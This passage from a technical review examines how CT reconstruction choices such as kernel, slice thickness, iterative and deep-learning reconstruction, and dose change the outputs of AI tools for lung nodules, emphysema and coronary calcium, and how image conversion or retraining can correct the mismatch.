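| B | Yes | 3.1% | 1.9% |
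| C | No | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| D | Yes | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| E | No | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| F | No | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The person with cancer has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89 with either kernel. With the old kernel, the hospital tests A, B, C and D and finds all three cancers, but with the new one it tests only A and misses two.

The scores in the example are realistic in size. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports that Sybil's median one-year risk was 3.1% for hospital patients with cancer and 1.1% for those without. When typical scores are this close together, a shift of one percentage point can move many people across a cut-off. The example shifts every score equally, but in practice some scores will rise and others fall, and people may change places in the ranking. Even then, the AUC can stay the same. Swapping the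 scores of E and F would not change it, because neither has cancer and the AUC only compares people with cancer to people without.

*Virtual-Eyes* (2025) shows a general shift in Sybil's scores, although the cause was cropping, not reconstruction. When scans were cropped to the lungs before analysis, Sybil rated fewer people as high-risk and missed more cancers. The largest gap between the score distributions with and without cropping was 0.117, so at one cut-off the share of people scoring below it changed by 11.7 percentage points. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), worsened from 0.092 to 0.145. Cropping also made Sybil worse at ranking people by risk. Because cropping removes far more from a scan than a change of kernel does, the size of this shift doesn't indicate how much a kernel change would affect the scores.

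The results of Simon and colleagues are reassuring for a programme that only ranks people, for example to decide which scans a radiologist reads first. A programme that sets screening intervals by a fixed risk cut-off should use one reconstruction and choose the cut-off on images made that way.

### Kernel subgroups in a recent malignancy model

Developers often support a claim of robustness with subgroup results. *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Median Technologies that finds nodules and estimates the malignancy of each. The system had an AUC of 0.98 on 2,159 people from the National Lung Screening Trial and 0.945 on 273 patients from other sources. Bodard and colleagues report that performance was stable across groups of scans with softer and sharper kernels.

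Such subgroups contain different patients, so differences between patients can hide or imitate an effect of the kernel. This problem also affects the study's scanner comparison. In the outside group, the AUC was lower on GE scanners. But GE machines made 72% of the European scans and only 8% of the American ones, and all the European patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which makes cancer harder to recognise. Bodard and colleagues attribute the lower AUC to the disease, not the scanner. They could have tested for a kernel effect directly by running the model on two reconstructions of each scan, as Mao and colleagues did with AVIEW.

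The trial scans also covered a limited range of kernels. When a scan had several series, the researchers picked the one whose kernel ranked highest on a list that put fairly sharp kernels first, such as B50f on Siemens scanners and LUNG on GE. They used a soft kernel only if no higher-ranked kernel was available. The list did not include B80f, the kernel that caused AVIEW to misclassify solid nodules as calcified. The results therefore support using this model with a moderately sharp kernel and slices under 5 mm, the study's limit. They do not cover ground-glass nodules, which the system does not assess.

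The model's design may make it less sensitive to texture than the ones Zhou and colleagues built. Neural networks that analyse the nodule in three dimensions supply about 92% of its nodule score, while classifiers that use radiomic features supply only about 6%. But neural networks can also pick up noise texture, and only a test on paired images would show whether these do.

### Iterative and deep learning reconstruction

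Most of this evidence concerns kernels, matrices and slice thickness. Very few studies have run a malignancy model on IR and DLR images of the same scans, but one recent study analyzed such images to test the features these models use. In *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on CT radiomics reproducibility*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) scanned 94 patients with nodules twice in a row on a GE scanner, once at 5.43 mSv and once at 0.86 mSv. They reconstructed the low-dose scans with FBP, with ASIR-V at 50% and with TrueFidelity at three strengths, always with the same kernel and 1.25 mm slices. The table shows the mean concordance for all 104 features and for the texture features among them.

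| Low-dose images compared | All features | Texture features |
|---|---|---|
| FBP and ASIR-V | 0.943 | 0.922 |
| TrueFidelity Low and ASIR-V | 0.950 | 0.931 |
| TrueFidelity Medium and ASIR-V | 0.938 | 0.916 |
| TrueFidelity High and ASIR-V | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| TrueFidelity High and FBP | 0.909 | 0.876 |

Shape and first-order features hardly changed, with average agreement of at least 0.98 in every comparison. Texture features changed more, and the change grew with the strength of the DLR. TrueFidelity at its low setting was closer to ASIR-V than FBP was.

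The ranking reversed when Zhu and colleagues compared the two doses. Texture features agreed best between the standard and the low dose with TrueFidelity at high strength (0.914, against 0.897 with FBP and 0.896 with ASIR-V). Strong denoising removes much of the noise that distinguishes the two doses, which also makes the images less like those from an older reconstruction. The better strength therefore depends on the images used to train the model. High strength should give the most consistent features if the model was trained on DLR images at several doses. For a model trained on FBP or ASIR-V images, low strength is safer, and it also reduces the loss of contrast that Viry and colleagues measured in faint structures.

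These features look far more reproducible than those in the study by Emaminejad and colleagues, partly because Zhu and colleagues kept the kernel and slice thickness constant. Their nodules also varied more, from ground-glass to solid. The concordance coefficient compares the change between two images with the spread between nodules, so a more varied group gives higher values even if the images change just as much.

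The nodules were large for screening, with an average size of 14.9 mm. Across the low-dose reconstructions, features varied by an average of 14% in nodules under 10 mm and 5% in those of 20 to 30 mm. Features also varied more in ground-glass nodules than in part-solid or solid ones. In a screening programme, where most nodules are small, the reconstruction will probably change the features by more than the averages in the table. The study could not test whether the changes affect diagnosis, because only four of the 84 nodules with a tissue diagnosis were benign.

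Even when image features agree well on average between reconstructions, a model's scores may change, because the model may depend on the few features that change most. A hospital can switch its radiologists to DLR without switching its risk model at the same time. As with follow-up measurements, the technologist can make a second reconstruction with the old settings, and the hospital can keep sending it to the model until someone has compared the scores on both.

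## Choosing the reconstruction for emphysema and coronary calcium

Hospitals increasingly run AI on lung cancer screening scans to look also for emphysema and coronary calcium, which are common in smokers. In emphysema, the walls between the lung's air sacs break down and leave pockets of air. Coronary calcium is the hardened part of deposits in the heart's arteries, and a larger amount means a higher risk of a heart attack. Software usually measures emphysema by counting voxels below a fixed threshold of −950 HU, and calcium by counting those above 130 HU. Noise can push voxels across either threshold, so a new reconstruction can change the result even when the patient hasn't changed. Screening programmes standardise the dose and coverage of these scans but not the reconstruction, according to the October 2026 review *Opportunistic Cardiovascular Assessment During Lung Cancer Screening with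 Low-Dose Computed Tomography*.

### How noise can look like emphysema

The emphysema score is the percentage of lung voxels below −950 HU. Suppose healthy lung measures −870 HU on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30 HU, the threshold is 2.7 standard deviations below the average, and 0.4% of healthy voxels fall below it. If the noise is 80 HU, the threshold is only one standard deviation below the average, and 16% do. The mean HU is the same in both images, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

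In *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans*, Bunk, Bruins Slot and colleagues (2026) treated scores under 5% as no emphysema and scores of 15% or more as severe. By those limits, the healthy lung in the noisier image would be classed as having severe emphysema.

The tested Siemens software counts dark voxels only if they form a connected cluster of at least 50. With noise of 30 HU, an average of 0.1 of a voxel's 26 neighbours would be dark by chance, so false clusters stay tiny. With noise of 80 HU, about four would be dark, and false clusters could easily grow past 50 voxels. This safeguard therefore helps with moderate noise but probably not with the strongest noise.

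Average HU values can also differ between scanners. Atha, Eddy and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonized low‐dose computed tomographic protocols for quantitative lung imaging using dose modulation*, matched low-dose protocols with IR or DLR on ten scanners. The HU value of air still differed from the reference scanner's by an average of 12 HU, and by up to 28.5 HU. If healthy lung measured 12 HU lower in the first example, the share of voxels below the threshold would triple to 1.2%.

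### Emphysema scores with FBP, IR and DLR

den Harder, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Emphysema quantification using chest CT*, scanned 22 patients four times in one session on a Philips scanner. They reconstructed each scan with FBP, hybrid IR (iDose4) and MBIR (IMR). The table gives the median emphysema score at each median dose.

| Dose | FBP | Hybrid IR | MBIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 mSv | 5.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
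| 1.2 mSv | 8.0% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 mSv | 10.2% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.6 mSv | 14.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% |

With FBP, the score nearly tripled as the dose fell, although the patients' lungs were the same. It hardly changed with MBIR, because MBIR kept the noise low at every dose.

The IR scores may be accurate, since these patients had little emphysema and much of the FBP score may have been noise even at 2.2 mSv. However, researchers adopted the −950 HU threshold because it agreed well with emphysema seen in lung tissue on FBP images, and that evidence does not cover scores from much less noisy images. Den Harder and colleagues used FBP at 2.2 mSv as their reference and had no tissue samples, so their study cannot show which score is closest to the truth.

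Hybrid IR at 0.6 mSv agreed best with this reference, probably because its noise, measured in the aorta, was similar (33 against 38 HU). In *Emphysema Quantification Using Ultra-Low-Dose Chest CT*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with DLR. They scanned 32 men with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) on a GE scanner, once at 3.43 mSv and once at 0.39 mSv, and measured noise in the air inside the windpipe.

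| Images | Noise | Mean emphysema score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, FBP | 19.8 HU | 14.3% |
| Ultra-low dose, FBP | 34.1 HU | 17.6% |
| Ultra-low dose, ASIR-V 50% | 25.4 HU | 14.8% |
| Ultra-low dose, TrueFidelity Low | 21.6 HU | 13.6% |
| Ultra-low dose, TrueFidelity Medium | 16.3 HU | 12.3% |
| Ultra-low dose, TrueFidelity High | 10.5 HU | 11.8% |

Ultra-low-dose images with less noise always had lower scores. ASIR-V at 50% and TrueFidelity at its low setting came closest to the standard-dose score, while TrueFidelity's high setting gave a score 2.5 percentage points too low. The best strength therefore depends on the dose. Scans at an ordinary screening dose start with less noise, so the same setting would remove more than the comparison requires.

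Individual scores varied more than these averages. With TrueFidelity Low, 95% of the differences from the standard-dose score should lie within about 4.5 points of the average difference. Bunk and colleagues found almost exactly the same spread between two screening scans of the same person, taken about three months apart with the same reconstruction settings. Most of the individual variation with TrueFidelity Low may therefore be ordinary variation between scans.

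Changing the threshold is one way to compensate for a new reconstruction. To match their reference, den Harder and colleagues had to lower the threshold to −980 HU for FBP at 0.6 mSv and raise it to −930 HU for MBIR. With IR, the adjusted threshold still gave scores too low in patients with little emphysema and too high in those with more. A different measure worked better, the HU value below which the darkest 15% of the lung lies. Adjusting that percentage worked across the whole range of patients, but the study included only 22 people, too few to set new limits for general use.

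### Kernels and the emphysema score

A sharp kernel adds noise, so it should raise the emphysema score. In *Emphysema quantification using low-dose computed tomography with deep learning–based kernel conversion comparison*, Bak, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared low-dose and standard-dose scans of 131 people. According to a summary by the European Society of Radiology, a smooth kernel gave adequate scores at low dose, while a sharp one significantly overestimated emphysema. Software that converts sharp images to smoother ones reduced the difference.

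A newer result fits this explanation less well. Liu (2025), in *The Impact of Reconstruction Kernel and Hounsfield Unit Threshold on Emphysema Quantification*, ran Coreline Soft's AVIEW on screening scans with three Siemens kernels. The median score with the medium-soft D45f kernel was about ten times as high as with the soft B30f. But the very sharp B80f, which should give the most noise, produced scores as low as B30f. The software may filter very sharp images before it counts voxels, which would explain the low scores, but a hospital could not have predicted them from the kernel's sharpness. Scores also overlapped considerably between people radiologists judged to have emphysema and those they judged not to, so the score was not a reliable test on its own with any of the kernels.

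Some newer products use a neural network to recognise emphysema instead of counting voxels. *Comparative evaluation of emphysema quantification* (2025) compared the two approaches in 101 patients with COPD. The voxel count correlated weakly with the amount of air a patient could blow out in one second, and only on soft-kernel images (r = −0.28). The learned measure had a similarly weak correlation on both soft-kernel (−0.29) and lung-kernel images (−0.30). On soft-kernel images, it also correlated with how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood (−0.40), while the voxel count did not. A learned measure may therefore be less affected by the choice of kernel, but these correlations do not show that its scores stay the same when the kernel changes.

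### Why smoothing lowers the calcium score

The usual measure of coronary calcium is the Agatston score. In each slice, the software finds areas of at least 1 mm² above 130 HU. It multiplies each area by a weight that depends on the area's brightest voxel: 1 for 130 to 199 HU, 2 for 200 to 299, 3 for 300 to 399, and 4 for anything brighter. The score is the sum of these products over all slices. Common categories are 0, 1 to 99, 100 to 299, and 300 or more. Cardiologists gained their experience with this score on scans synchronised with the heartbeat, typically with a tube voltage of 120 kV, 3 mm slices and FBP, as *Developing a calibration method to utilize low‐dose chest CT* (2026) describes.

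Smoothing lowers the peak of a small deposit. Suppose a deposit reaches 150 HU in blood of 45 HU. If smoothing removes a fifth of its contrast, its peak drops to 129 HU, just below the 130 HU threshold, and it no longer counts. A deposit of 210 HU would drop to 177 HU, which lowers its weight from 2 to 1 and halves its score even if its area stays the same. Noise has the opposite effect. Noise of 20 HU almost never lifts a voxel of blood above 130 HU, but noise of 80 HU lifts 14% of them.

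In *Feasibility of deep learning-based image reconstruction using TrueFidelity for coronary calcium scoring* (September 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues measured the effect of reconstruction on coronary calcium scoring in 113 patients. They reconstructed the same raw data with FBP, ASIR-V at 80% and TrueFidelity at high strength.

| Comparison | Mean difference | Range expected for 95% of patients | Patients who moved to a lower category |
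|---|---|---|---|
| FBP minus IR | 11.0 | −34.8 to 56.8 | 1 |
| FBP minus DLR | 14.5 | −52.1 to 81.1 | 4 |
| IR minus DLR | 3.5 | −43.3 to 50.3 | 3 |

DLR placed four patients in a lower category than FBP did and none in a higher one. Three of the four scores fell from about 1 to 0, and the fourth fell from 110 to 95.2. The change to 0 matters because doctors treat a score of 0 as a sign of very low risk, which can influence whether they prescribe a statin.

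The wide range for FBP and DLR overstates the problem for most patients. The median difference was only 2 points, but the average FBP score was 462, and a few patients with very high scores can widen the range. The correlation between the methods was close to 1.000, so it alone would not have revealed the changes of category. A phantom test did not reveal them either, because the phantom's single deposit was 5 mm wide and scored between 59 and 60 with every method.

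These were dedicated cardiac scans, synchronised with the heartbeat, with 2.5 mm slices and an average radiation output of 7.8 mGy. A reader confirmed each calcium deposit. The results may not apply to automatic scoring of noisier screening scans.

Weaker settings seem safer for calcium scoring. *DLIR's Impact on Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring and Dose Reduction* describes a 2024 study in which TrueFidelity moved four patients to a lower category at low strength, six at medium and eight at high. IR can also lower the score. *Optimization of HU threshold for coronary artery calcium scans* (2019) cites reductions of 6 to 22% with one IR product and 8 to 48% with another, depending on its strength.

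MBIR had the opposite effect in *Systematic assessment of coronary calcium detectability* (2022), raising the median score from 61 to 81.5 and changing the category of 6% of patients. Hybrid IR and DLR gave scores close to those with FBP. MBIR's correction for the scanner's blur may have made the deposits brighter.

### Automatic calcium scoring on low-dose chest scans

A screening scan is not synchronised with the heartbeat, so moving arteries blur. The images are also noisier, and the series that suits nodule software often has thin slices and a sharp kernel. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Deep Learning-Based Image Conversion on Fully Automated Coronary Artery Calcium*, tested AVIEW's calcium software on such images from 225 people, using manual scores from cardiac scans within six months as the reference. They also processed the finished images to imitate a softer kernel,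 3 mm slices, or both.

| Low-dose images | Average error in Agatston score | Concordance with the cardiac scan |
|---|---|---|
| Thin slices, sharp kernel | +206.7 | 0.27 |
| Softer kernel only | +36.2 | 0.85 |
| 3 mm slices only | +37.6 | 0.71 |
| Softer kernel and 3 mm slices | −3.5 | 0.88 |

On the original images, the average error was enough to move a person from a score of 0 to the third of the four categories, and 59% of these people had no calcium on the cardiac scan. Softening the kernel or thickening the slices removed more than 80% of the average error, as expected if noise was the main cause.

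Too much averaging causes the opposite error, making calcium scores too low. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of fully automated deep-learning-based coronary artery calcium scoring*, denoised 851 low-dose scans with ClariCT.AI and then scored them with the same company's calcium software. Judged against cardiac scans, the software put 146 people (17.2%) in the wrong category, 135 of them too low. In 114 of those 135, a deposit had partly or wholly disappeared because the voxels averaged it with the surrounding tissue. In two other people, the software counted a sharpened edge of the heart as calcium.

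The software chose the right category for 94% of people in a group scanned with a standard GE kernel and 1.25 mm slices, but for only 72% in a group from Stanford whose slices averaged 4.9 mm. The groups also differed in other ways. A technologist who scored the Stanford low-dose images by hand chose the same category as the software in 96% of cases. Most of the errors therefore came from the images, and better scoring software could not have corrected them.

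Results are good when the images suit the task. Ochs, Ensle and colleagues (2026) ran Riverain's ClearRead CT CAC on 323 screening scans with soft kernels and 2 mm slices in *Agreement and workflow efficiency of AI-based coronary artery calcification quantification*. The software assigned the same category as semi-automatic scoring of the same images in 86.7% of cases. A different reconstruction would not fix the largest errors, which came from calcium in the heart valves and aorta.

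None of these three studies compared IR with DLR on the same screening scans. Calcium scores are not very repeatable even when the reconstruction stays the same. In the study by Bunk and colleagues, only 72.6% of people stayed in the same calcium category on the second scan. A small effect of DLR would therefore be hard to notice in one patient, but it could still shift the results of a whole programme.

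### One series or several

No single series suits all these algorithms, even when they come from one company. Mao and colleagues found that AVIEW labelled nodule types best on 1 mm images with the D45f kernel, but the same kernel raised emphysema scores tenfold in Liu's study. AVIEW's calcium software needed softer images than the thin, sharp ones that many nodule detectors use.

Reconstructing a separate series solves this without another scan. *Exploring the prevalence and clinical impact of carotid plaque burden* (2026) describes a screening study that reconstructed a series for calcium scoring from ultra-low-dose scans. The series had 1 mm slices and used a soft kernel that also corrected for X-ray energy, which affects the HU value of calcium.

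In many hospitals, two series would probably be enough. The nodule software would receive the thin series its manufacturer specifies, and the emphysema and calcium software would share a soft series with slices of 1 to 3 mm. Canadian and German screening rules require a sharp and a soft series for radiologists, so the soft series often exists and the hospital only has to send it to the right program. But if that series uses strong DLR, it may lower both the emphysema and calcium scores, and a third series with hybrid IR or low-strength DLR is safer.

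Each extra series takes up storage and computing time, and someone may send it to the wrong algorithm. That mistake can be serious, since a sharp series raised the average calcium score by more than 200 points. The hospital should route each series to its algorithm by kernel and slice thickness, and record which series produced each result.

Some products accept only a single series for all tasks. That series should suit the nodule software, because the purpose of the scan is to find lung cancer. Radiologists can grade coronary calcium by eye instead, which guidelines allow. In the study by Ochs and colleagues, this took the two readers an average of 16 and 24 seconds per scan.

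## Correcting a mismatch between the images and the algorithm

When a hospital's images do not suit its algorithm, the simplest remedy is to send the algorithm a different series from the same scan. If no suitable series exists, software can convert the images. A developer can also retrain the algorithm on more varied images, or train the reconstruction and the algorithm together. Each remedy needs more data and more access to the software than the one before. Researchers have mostly tested how these remedies affect image quality or image features, and much less often how they affect diagnoses.

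### Sending the algorithm its own series

*Assessing the influence of kernel selection on chest computed tomography image quality* (2026) notes that earlier research favours sharp kernels for assessing nodules and smooth ones for computer-aided detection. The four detectors that Chen, Gao and colleagues tested fit this pattern. AVIEW's sensitivity per scan more than doubled when Mao and colleagues gave it medium-soft images instead of very sharp ones. No conversion or retraining experiment described below raised sensitivity as much, although the very sharp kernel was an extreme mismatch.

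This remedy fails when the wrong series reaches the algorithm. Routing software usually selects a series by the kernel name in the image file, but there are many names. Bodard and colleagues listed more than 60 Siemens kernels as smooth, many of which differ only in an added number. The name can also be too vague, since Soliman found the label "STANDARD" on both FBP and IR images. A hospital can avoid both problems by giving the algorithm's series a unique description in the scan protocol, as Gundersen does with "Lung CAD".

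A hospital group with several scanner models also has to make the image series it sends to the algorithm similar on all of them. Jordan and Misseldine did this for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using GE's Chest kernel as the reference. The closest matches were Br36f or Br41f on Siemens scanners and C on a Philips scanner. They rejected Bl57f, a common Siemens lung kernel, because it exaggerated edges too much for reliable nodule measurement.

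Jordan and Misseldine's final protocols switch off iterative reconstruction on every scanner, including one with an expected output of only 0.6 mGy. This makes the images more alike but noisier. At that dose, the detector that Tsuchiya and colleagues tested found slightly fewer nodules with filtered back projection than with the other methods. Jordan and Misseldine did not test any AI on the matched images, so it is unclear whether the consistency is worth the extra noise.

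### Converting finished images

Sometimes the right series was never reconstructed and the raw data are no longer available. In *Continuous Conversion of CT Kernel using Switchable CycleGAN with AdaIN*, Yang, Kim and Ye (2020) give this as the reason for converting finished images from one kernel to another, a form of harmonisation.

The simplest converters need no training. *Consensus in the Parliament of AI* (2025) describes one that blurs an image by increasing amounts and takes the differences between the blurred versions, which splits the image into six bands from fine to coarse detail. It multiplies each of the five finer bands by

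λ = (standard deviation of the band in a reference image) / (standard deviation of the band in this image)

and adds the bands together again. It repeats the process until every λ lies between 0.95 and 1.05. If the finest band varies by 60 HU in a sharp image and by 20 HU in the reference, the converter shrinks it to a third. This weakens fine vessels as much as noise, because both are in the same band. Converting a soft image into a sharp one is harder, since the converter amplifies the remaining noise but cannot restore detail that the soft kernel removed.

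A neural network can learn the conversion voxel by voxel from paired reconstructions. Such pairs do not exist across manufacturers, because each patient was scanned on only one machine, but a cycleGAN can learn from unpaired images. One network converts images from kernel A to kernel B and another converts them back, while two more networks learn to distinguish converted images from real ones. Training penalises any difference between the original image and the result of the round trip. However, the converted image can be wrong even when the round trip succeeds, because the first network could thin every small vessel and the second could thicken it again.

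### Seven converters on the same scans

Yadav and colleagues compared seven converters using the raw data of 100 people eligible for lung cancer screening. The original scans had an output of about 2 mGy, and the researchers added noise to simulate 25% and 10% of that dose. They reconstructed all three doses with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel, using a form of FBP and 1 mm slices. The full-dose image with the medium kernel was the reference, and each converter adjusted the other eight versions to resemble it. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained the networks on 80 scans and tested them on the other 20, so that every scan was used for testing.

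They then calculated 18 intensity features and 68 texture features over the whole lung and measured how well each version agreed with the reference. They counted a concordance coefficient above 0.9 as good agreement and one below 0.8 as poor. Before conversion, the coefficient averaged 0.97 for intensity features and 0.50 for texture features.

The kernel's effect on texture depended on the dose. At full dose, texture agreed well with the reference for both the smooth and the sharp kernel. At a quarter of the dose, agreement was still good with the smooth kernel but only about 0.09 with the sharp one. At a tenth of the dose, agreement with the sharp kernel was almost absent, at 0.04. A sharp kernel that causes little trouble at screening dose may therefore cause a severe mismatch in an ultra-low-dose protocol.

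The table shows how closely the converted images matched the reference, averaged over the eight versions.

| Converter | Type | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.7 | 0.59 |
| BM3D | Conventional denoising | 26.6 | 0.60 |
| Histogram matching | Brightness adjustment | 27.7 | 0.63 |
| SRResNet | Plain convolutional network | 35.5 | 0.83 |
| RRDB | Plain convolutional network | 35.6 | 0.83 |
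| Pix2Pix | GAN | 32.1 | 0.76 |
| SNGAN | GAN | 32.8 | 0.77 |
| WGAN | GAN | 30.9 | 0.73 |

The plain convolutional networks produced the closest images, but the GANs produced the most reproducible features. Five of the eight versions had poor texture agreement before conversion, and each of the three GANs raised all five to good. The plain networks raised only the two versions at a quarter of the dose to good, and texture agreement for the three at a tenth of the dose stayed between 0.8 and 0.9. With SNGAN, texture agreement averaged 0.97.

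Yadav and colleagues also tested deep features, which are numbers a neural network calculates internally. They used five from DeepLungIPN, a published model that estimates cancer risk. Agreement averaged 0.68 before conversion and 0.84 with SNGAN. No network brought any version up to good agreement if it had started below that level. Conversion worked least well on these features, which are the closest of the three types to a diagnosis.

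The study did not test whether conversion changed any diagnosis or improved its accuracy. Few of the scans contained the kind of nodule DeepLungIPN was designed for, and all the scans came from one scanner model. The texture results also describe the lung as a whole, and a converter that reproduces average lung texture could still alter a small nodule.

Conversion can also do harm when the images already suit the algorithm. BM3D, which averages similar patches of an image, reduced the texture agreement of the sharp full-dose images from good to poor. A hospital should therefore measure the mismatch first and leave the images unconverted if it is small.

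### Why the closest image can have the wrong texture

Much of the grain in a CT image is random, so a converter cannot predict it. A network trained to minimise voxel error does best by leaving that part out. Suppose the reference image has noise of 40 HU and the converter reproduces the anatomy perfectly. Without any grain, the converted image differs from the reference by 40 HU (root mean square). If the converter adds its own grain of 40 HU, the image gains the texture of the reference, but the difference grows to √(40² + 40²), or 57 HU, and the PSNR falls by 3 dB.

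In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, the best plain network beat the best GAN by about 3 dB. This matches the example partly by coincidence, because their nine versions came from the same raw data and shared some noise. But the example still shows how a GAN can score worse on image similarity but better on texture.

An algorithm trained on grainy images may work better on an image with added grain, even though a radiologist may prefer the image without it. The grain contains no information about the patient and helps only by making the image more like the algorithm's training images.

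Denoising before analysis can cause a worse failure by removing the lesion along with the noise. Sereda and Jha trained a denoiser on chest scans from eight patients and tested it on two others. The denoiser raised the PSNR but reduced the detectability of low-contrast lesions to 46% of its value in the noisy images. Two patients are too few for a reliable percentage, but Chen, Liu and Yang's comparison of seven denoising networks points in the same direction. Most of those networks made a commercial detector miss a faint nodule.

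### Converters that change the anatomy

Training a GAN to produce realistic grain can also cause it to add or erase anatomy. For example, if the people scanned with the target kernel had more emphysema than those scanned with the source kernel, the converter could darken healthy lung to make its output look more like the target scans.

In *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography*, Krishnan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in screening scans reconstructed with seven kernels from three manufacturers. They compared standard cycleGANs, which need a separate model for each pair of kernels, with a single "multipath" model that handles all 42 possible conversions. Both worked well when converting between kernels from the same manufacturer. Emphysema scores from GE's LUNG and STANDARD kernels typically differed by 19.2 percentage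 points before conversion, 0.6 after conversion with a standard cycleGAN and 1.1 after conversion with the multipath model.

Conversion between manufacturers was less accurate. Images made with the reference, a soft Siemens kernel, had a median emphysema score of 6.6%. The multipath model overcorrected the Philips C images, raising their median from 3.0% to 9.1%. The groups contained different people, but after adjustment for age, sex and smoking, the converted Philips images still scored 2.2 points too high.

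The researchers also ran segmentation software before and after conversion to check whether the outlines of muscle, fat and lung vessels had moved. The standard cycleGANs removed the kernel's effect on emphysema scores for four of six kernels, compared with three for the multipath model, but they preserved muscle and fat much less well. A correct emphysema score therefore does not show that the anatomy is intact. The segmentation check would not reveal a missing 5 mm nodule either, because the software did not outline nodules.

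One safeguard is to include anatomy in the training. In *Anatomy-Guided Multi-Path CycleGAN for Lung CT Kernel Harmonization* (2026), Krishnan, Li and colleagues gave the model labelled organs and tissues and penalised changes in their brightness, which preserved muscle and fat better. In *Harmonizing the National Lung Screening Trial* (2026), Krishnan, Kim and colleagues then applied a model of this type to 105,191 scans. For the same two GE kernels, the typical difference in emphysema scores fell from 19.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

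In the large study, simple histogram matching gave smaller voxel errors in lung and muscle than the neural network did for two pairs of Philips kernels. The researchers left out Toshiba scans because the noise texture in those scans is hard to convert. After a further step that filled in tissue missing at the edges of the images, they inspected every result by eye and rejected 999 scans converted to the soft kernel and 676 converted to the hard one. These are at most 1% of the total. A research archive can drop these scans, but a hospital would have to find failed conversions before the algorithm analysed them.

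Newer converters use flow-based models, which learn to move an image gradually towards the target. *RA-CMF* (2026) corrects some regions of the image more than others, aiming to make radiomic features more reliable. *Dynamics-Guided Conditional MeanFlow from Regional Interaction to Internal Revision* (2026) converts images from GE's STANDARD kernel to LUNG and compares them with real LUNG images by PSNR and SSIM. Yadav and colleagues' work with GANs showed that these scores do not indicate which converter best reproduces texture.

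Developers can test a converter on the 649 phantom scans in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025), which were taken on 13 scanners at five doses. Every scan is available with FBP and IR, and two scanners also supply DLR images. Because the phantom never changes, any consistent difference between scanners that remains after conversion is an error. However, all the FBP and IR images use soft-tissue kernels, and only the lowest two doses, 1 and 3 mGy, are close to screening doses.

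The clearest evidence that converting images can help a detector concerns slice thickness. *Deep Learning-Based Slice Thickness Reduction for Computer-Aided Detection of Lung Nodules* (2024) describes a network that turns 5 mm slices into 1 mm slices. On 687 chest scans, the network raised a detector's sensitivity from 82.6% to 91.6% at two false positives per scan, with the largest gains for small nodules. The AUC for identifying scans with nodules rose from 0.867 to 0.902. Some part-solid nodules that looked like ground-glass on the thick slices became recognisable as part-solid. Real 1 mm slices are still preferable when the raw data exist, because the network has to estimate what lies between the thick slices.

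### Retraining on varied reconstructions

Retraining makes the algorithm work on more kinds of image. It requires labelled scans with different doses and kernels, which the developer usually has to simulate.

To simulate a lower dose, software adds noise to the raw data. If N photons arrived along a line, the variance of the measured attenuation is about 1/N. At a fraction a of the dose it would be 1/(aN), so the software has to add noise with a variance of

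(1 − a)/(aN)

For 10,000 photons, the original noise is 1%. Simulating a quarter of the dose requires adding 1.7% noise, which combines with the original noise to give 2%, the level expected with 2,500 photons. Accurate simulators also model electronic noise and the filter that shapes the X-ray beam. The developer can then reconstruct the noisy data with several kernels and train on all the versions with the same labels.

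Public collections of labelled scans rarely include raw data. Without it, software can calculate artificial projections from the finished images, add noise to them and reconstruct the images again. These projections already contain the effects of the original kernel and noise, so the result is less realistic than one made from raw data.

Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics*, measured the benefit of training on degraded images. They trained classifiers on nodules in standard-dose scans of 695 people and tested them on real low-dose scans of other people. They degraded the training images in three ways: by adding noise to artificial projections, by using a network that imitated an accurate simulator, and by using a cycleGAN that learned from real low-dose scans.

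Without degradation, the classifier had an AUC of 0.789 and a sensitivity of 57%. The cycleGAN images gave the most balanced results, with an AUC of 0.861, a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 86%. The test set contained only about 35 nodules labelled malignant, so the improvement in sensitivity amounts to about six nodules. Those labels came from radiologists' ratings, not from biopsies.

The cycleGAN had also learned from all the real low-dose scans, including the test set, but without their labels. The experiment therefore shows what a hospital might gain by adapting an algorithm to its own images, but not how the algorithm would perform on images from a scanner not used in training.

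*Adaptation to CT Reconstruction Kernels by Enforcing Cross-domain Feature Maps Consistency* (2022) addresses how software that outlines COVID-19 in the lung can handle kernels absent from its training data. The method uses pairs of images that differ only in the kernel, and penalises the network when its internal features differ within a pair. The pairs need no labels, which makes them much easier to collect. The trained network generalised better to new kernels. Soliman found that features shifted similarly across four manufacturers, which suggests that training a nodule detector on one manufacturer's kernels may help with another's.

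Varied training data may also explain why some detectors tolerate noise. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* (2022) describes a detector that remained stable across doses in a phantom, and suggests that this was because its training data came from several institutions. The researchers did not train a second version on uniform data for comparison, so the explanation is unproven.

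Retraining on simulated images fails if the simulation is wrong. Soliman's images exaggerated the kernel's effect on nodule size and understated its effect on texture, so an algorithm trained on images like these would learn to tolerate the wrong changes. Too much tolerance can also reduce performance. When Zhou and colleagues restricted their cancer model to stable features, its AUC in cross-validation was slightly lower. Hospitals can seldom retrain an algorithm themselves, because only the manufacturer can retrain a commercial product.

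### Training reconstruction and diagnosis together

The most demanding remedy is to train the network that makes the image with the diagnostic task in mind. Training minimises a combined loss, like the one Li, Li and Anastasio used to retrain their denoiser:

(1 − α) × image error + α × task error

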